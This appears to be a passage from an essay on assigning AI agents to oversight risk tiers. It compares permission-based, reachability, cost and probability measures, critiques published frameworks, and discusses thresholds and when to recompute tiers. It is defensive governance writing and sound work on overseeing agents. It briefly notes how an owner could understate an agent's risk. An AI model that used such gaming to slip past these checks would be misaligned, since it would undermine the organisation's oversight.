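Some regulators use training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, to identify models that deserve scrutiny. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend this measure because it tracks risk, is easy to calculate, is hard to circumvent, and can be verified by outsiders. Similar criteria apply to measures for agents, with a few additions.

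| Test | Permissions | Closure | Steps | Cost | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells agents apart | Yes | Hardly | With a low limit | If the target costs money | If attempts are few |
| An added tool never lowers the tier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In theory |
| Survives redrawing the graph | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| An outsider can check it | Yes | Inside the organisation | With an agreed graph | Mostly | Hardly |
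| An owner can't easily understate it | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Shows the owner what to change | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes |

All five methods pass the test on added tools because a new tool adds arrows and leaves the old routes in place, so the agent's shortest, cheapest or most likely route can't get worse. Averages fail this test. If a payment tool scores 3 and a calendar reader scores 1, an agent with only the payment tool averages 3, and adding the calendar reader lowers the average to 2. Probability can also fail in practice if testers measure it again after each change and the agent happens to do worse with an extra tool. An assessor can avoid this by keeping the higher estimate until there is a good reason to drop it.

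Heim and Koessler point out that a developer who trains with less compute to stay under a threshold generally gets a less capable model, so avoiding the threshold also reduces the risk. Declared permissions mostly work the same way, because an owner who removes a payment tool to get a lower tier has made the agent less dangerous. Step counts don't work this way, because an owner can add a step with a forwarding mailbox that provides no protection. An owner could understate a probability by testing the agent against the most careful clerk in the company. An owner could also understate a closure by leaving out just one person who reads the agent's output, though an outsider could catch this by asking staff who writes the summaries they rely on.

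Even where a closure separates agents well, it gives an owner little help in choosing what to change. In an example adapted from *ResidualAuth* (2026), the company gives two agents access to supplier records. In one version, the first agent also passes its access to the second. The closure is the same in both versions, because both agents can open the records. But if the company revokes the access it gave the second agent, that agent can still open the records only in the version where the first agent passed its access on. With five agents, at least 1,024 arrangements of grants share one closure but respond differently to later changes, so the owner needs the graph itself as well as the list of what is reachable.

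### Where to draw the line

A cut-off turns a number into a tier. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose one for agents at financial institutions. Their score is

*R* = 0.6 × (*I* × *A*) + 0.4 × *T*

where *I* rates the worst harm from a wrong output from 1 to 10, and *A* rates the agent's freedom from human review from 1 to 5. *T* adds up weights for the agent's tools, from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for irreversible actions such as wire transfers, and stops at 20. The highest possible score is 38. Agents that score at least 28.5, which is 75% of the maximum, go in the top tier, and those below 15.2, or 40%, go in the bottom one.

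The cap on *T* prevents a long list of harmless tools from raising an agent's tier. An indexer with 60 read-only tools scores only 9.2. But the formula puts every agent whose actions all need a person's approval in the bottom tier, because such an agent can score at most 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14. This includes even an agent that prepares wire transfers, so the approver's judgement is the main protection.

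The formula does take some account of people like the clerk. It suggests a harm rating of 5 for an agent whose recommendations go to a person with real authority, which describes the invoice reader. If nobody reviews its summaries one by one, *A* is 5, and a single tool for reading internal data gives

0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 15.2

This score is exactly at the cut-off, so the invoice reader is in the middle tier. If it passes unusual invoices to a person and only routine summaries go unreviewed, *A* is 4, the score is 12.2 and it falls in the bottom tier. Two assessors could easily disagree about which description is right.

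Judgements like these can also move agents out of the top tier. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's example, an agent that reports on a bank's capital scores 29.00. With a harm rating of 9 instead of 10, it would score 26.6 and drop a tier. The business that owns the agent assigns this rating, but the chief risk officer or a delegate must countersign it.

An agent's owner is therefore also a poor choice to set the threshold, since the owner could set it just above the agent's score. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* leaves its threshold to whoever is responsible for security policy, who should record the reasons for it. It would also help to set the threshold before anyone sees how particular agents score. Heim and Koessler point out that a low threshold catches harmless systems and a high one misses dangerous ones.

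For agents near the line, an organisation can use two cut-offs instead of one. *MemSentry* (2026), a system that looks for malicious entries in an agent's memory, has an acceptance threshold of 0.30 and a quarantine threshold of 0.70. Narayanan and Nagaraj take a similar approach to monitoring an agent's reasoning for changes. If a change slightly exceeds the threshold, a person reads a sample of the reasoning, and the agent goes offline only if the excess is large or persistent. Narayanan and Nagaraj argue that a single threshold merges the decision to investigate with the decision to stop the agent.

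The same approach would work for tiers. The invoice reader's 15.2 and 12.2 would both fall in a band that requires a closer look at who acts on its summaries, and its tier would depend on what that review finds instead of on a fraction of a point.

### Fixed and adjustable categories

The harder objection is to having fixed categories at all. Engin and Hand (2025), in *Towards Adaptive Categories*, argue that static tiers increasingly misdescribe AI systems. One model can summarise articles for one user and support clinical decisions for another. A system's behaviour can also drift as its data changes, without any event to prompt reclassification. They also point out that people may come to defer to a tool that is officially only advisory, which gives it decision-making power that nobody granted it, much as in the invoice reader's case.

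Engin and Hand would instead score each system on three continuous scales: its authority to decide, its autonomy in carrying out a process, and how responsibility for its results is divided. Regulators would then set thresholds on these scales and adjust them as evidence accumulated. Lenders already do this with credit scores, accepting lower scores when the economy is growing and requiring higher ones in a downturn. Doctors similarly divide body mass index, a continuous measure, into categories at 25 and 30.

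The best argument for fixed categories is that people can plan around them. A company that knows an agent with a payment tool always goes in the top tier can decide, before building the agent, whether it wants that tool. Fixed categories also make it easier to compare companies. If each company adjusts its own thresholds, "medium risk" soon means something different at each one, and a company with too many high-risk agents can reclassify some of them by raising its threshold.

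Engin and Hand accept part of this. They warn that rules which change too quickly create uncertainty, and compare the problem to a statistical model that mistakes noise for a pattern. They think owners could have enough certainty if they knew how thresholds change and on what evidence. That seems plausible for a regulator with a public procedure, but less so for a company that both sets the threshold and benefits from it.

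Authority, autonomy and accountability are also harder to measure than body mass index, which needs only a tape measure and scales, and Engin and Hand leave validated measures of them to future research. For now, the practical part of their proposal is the hybrid, in which fixed tiers such as those in the EU's AI Act set minimum requirements and continuous measurement adjusts oversight within each tier.

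They also note that in credit scoring, lenders can slightly adjust the definition of a "bad" customer if the new definition is easier to predict. An assessor of agents could do the same, replacing "could cause a misdirected payment" with "writes text that a payment clerk acts on". The second description fits the concern less exactly, but an auditor can check it in an afternoon.

### What published frameworks measure

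*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) sorts agents into fixed risk tiers. It scores each agent from 1 to 3 on 12 dimensions, including its supervision, the systems it reaches, the reversibility of its actions and the ways data can leave. (The framework by Khoo and colleagues is also called ARC but is unrelated.) An agent is high-risk if it scores 3 on any dimension or works with full autonomy, medium-risk if its highest score is 2, and low-risk if every score is 1.

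Liu and colleagues also make an agent medium-risk if its scores average 1.5 or more, to separate medium from low. The average never changes the result, because an agent can't average 1.5 without scoring at least 2 somewhere, and a single 2 already makes it medium. So ARC also applies the maximum rule, but to a longer list of scores.

Very few agents come out low because each has 12 chances to score 2 or 3. Liu and colleagues score seven typical kinds of agent and rate four high, three medium and none low. Tool-using agents are high because they contact outside services and have several ways to send data out. On the same scale, the web researcher, support agent and general assistant would be high, and the file sorter and invoice reader, which handle internal data, would be medium. So ARC still puts the invoice reader in the same tier as the file sorter, and its tiers carry 0.97 bits of information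 about the five agents, compared with 1.52 for the simple permissions rule.

One of the seven results also looks wrong by ARC's own scale. The typical commerce agent scores 1 for the actions it may take, which is meant for read-only or advisory agents. But Liu and colleagues define commerce agents by their ability to carry out transactions, and full authority to do that scores 3, which would make the agent high-risk instead of medium. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective.

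They also consider whether ARC is too restrictive, since a single score of 3 brings the heaviest controls, and cite voice technology in Britain's National Health Service as a useful tool with high-risk features. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. That is a good reason to use the maximum score rather than the average, but it doesn't help a reviewer choose among 50 high-risk agents when there is time to review only ten.

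ARC doesn't use the cost or the probability of reaching a target through others. Its closest dimension, temporal coupling, separates isolated actions from chained workflows and continuous loops without estimating how likely a chain is to succeed. The same gap appears elsewhere:

- The Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025) describes a score that multiplies criticality, autonomy, permissions and impact. The examples run from 1, for a content helper, to 48, for an agent that can change access policies in a live system.
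- OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, scores ten features of an agent at 0, 0.5 or 1. It calls for a shift from "exploitability" to "probability", but uses the result to rate vulnerabilities, not an agent's indirect reach.
- Nagaraj and Lee include a probability of harmful action and propose tiers based partly on reachable scope, but their numbers are illustrative.
- Narayanan and Nagaraj follow every dependency between agents, but only to decide which agents to block when one fails a test. In their simulation of 17 agents, one failure blocked six others. An agent's position in the graph doesn't affect its tier.

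Work on attacks comes closer. *ATAG* scores whole paths through an application using attack success rates, and MemSentry includes the share of a company's assets within three steps downstream of an attack in the graph, with a weight of 0.10. Both rank threats to a system rather than assign agents to tiers. None of these frameworks includes indirect cost, and only the attack analyses include indirect probability.

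### Combining the measures

A company doesn't have to choose one method. Three combinations are easy to try on the five agents.

| Agent | Permissions plus internal routes | Expected loss per attempt on a listed target | Upper tier for open internet, strangers or spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| File sorter | Low | $0 | No |
| Invoice reader | High | $500 | No |
| Web researcher | Medium | $200 | Yes |
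| Support agent | High | $500 | Yes |
| General assistant | High | $200 | Yes |

The second column starts from the permissions tier and raises it if the agent can reach something worse inside the company's own systems and staff. This corrects the invoice reader's rating. The company can realistically draw the graph of these connections because it controls them. The column deliberately leaves out the web researcher's route, which runs through an outside email provider. Microsoft's July 2026 guidance on agent permissions supports analysing access in combination. It describes an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository, each of which looks low-risk alone.

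Internal closures can also put agents in one class. In a company where anyone can email anyone, every agent that writes to staff reaches whatever the staff can do. The assessor could count only people whose job includes acting on the agent's output, which keeps the invoice reader's arrow to the clerk and may drop the support agent's. But the analysis is then no longer conservative, because clerks sometimes act on messages they should ignore.

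A company can also shorten internal routes. Under *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026), a chain of calls between agents follows the strictest rules of any agent in it, can use only the tools that all of them may use, and can't exceed a set length. Enforcing that limit closes longer routes made of calls between agents, whereas a step limit in an analysis only ignores them. The enforced limit doesn't close routes that pass through people, such as a clerk who reads a summary.

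The third column applies weighted reach only to a short list of severe targets. Weighting every possible effect would take thousands of estimates, while weighting three targets for five agents takes only 15. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) similarly draws a tree of attacks and defences for each possible attacker goal and calculates risk for the whole path. The estimates are still rough, and they don't cover targets left off the list.

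A low estimated chance of irreversible harm may not be enough to justify leaving an agent a route to it. Nagaraj and Lee prove that if review can't intercept an irreversible action, neither detection nor reversal can substitute for preventing it. This doesn't apply to a payment that requires prior approval, because the approval step intercepts it. But where a deletion or transfer happens immediately, it is better for the owner to remove the route than to argue about how likely the harm is.

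The rule in the last column is the easiest to compute. Each of its three triggers is a first step towards the shared points, such as labour marketplaces, that make closures collapse, so under this rule the collapse is a reason for scrutiny. An owner can move an agent out of the upper tier by restricting it to approved sites or recipients, or by giving it no money. The rule misses the invoice reader, which has none of the triggers, and it will put most agents in the upper tier if most have open internet access.

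These designs work better in sequence. Heim and Koessler recommend compute thresholds only as an initial filter, after which closer evaluation decides which safeguards a model needs. Precautionary safeguards can apply from the start if developers may remove them once they prove unnecessary. For agents, the filter could be the three triggers plus a check for whether anyone who could cause a listed harm acts on the agent's output as part of their job. Only the file sorter would pass without review. Weighted estimates would then rank the other four.

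This arrangement uses each measure where it is strongest. An outsider can check the filter, and a bad estimate about the clerk can misplace the invoice reader in the queue but can't drop it to the bottom tier. The arrangement still depends on estimates, and if nearly every agent in a company fails the filter, the estimates determine nearly the whole ranking.

### When to recompute a tier

Any tier describes an agent at one moment, a limitation that Liu and colleagues acknowledge for ARC. They advise repeating the assessment when an agent's abilities, tools or deployment context change. The Cloud Security Alliance would also repeat it when a supplier's contract comes up for renewal. Microsoft warns about changes too gradual to look like a decision. For example, a team might give an agent a read-only role, later want it to fix the problems it finds, and grant broader write access than intended.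 Microsoft recommends requiring new approval whenever a workflow changes materially.

An agent needs a new assessment when its underlying model is updated, even if its permissions stay the same, because it may have become more persuasive or easier to fool. Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend an agent as soon as its provider changes the model and reinstate it only after it passes its tests again. Several agents often run on the same model, so one update can make all their probability estimates out of date at once.

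An agent's graph-based tier can also change even if the agent stays the same. Adding an arrow to the graph may extend the reach of every agent that can get to the arrow's starting point. For example, if the company lets the clerk edit the list of approved bank accounts, that change affects the three agents that can reach the clerk (the invoice reader, the support agent and the web researcher), but it would not appear in any of their permissions lists. A company that uses internal closures therefore needs to recompute them when staff change roles as well as when agents change tools.

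People's habits change too. Engin and Hand suggest that a hospital track how often clinicians override a diagnostic system, because a falling rate may mean that the system has gained authority in practice. The company could likewise track how often the clerk corrects the invoice reader's summaries. Fewer corrections could mean better summaries or less checking, and the company could tell which by putting a few deliberate errors in test summaries. If the clerk has stopped checking, a misdirected payment has become more likely even though the agent, its tools and the graph haven't changed.

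Tiers based on cost need scheduled reviews as well as triggered ones, because prices fall without any action by the company. If the cut-off moves, the assessor should recompute every agent's tier at once. When the company plans a change, such as giving an agent a new tool, the assessor should recompute the tier before the change takes effect, while the company can still refuse the tool.
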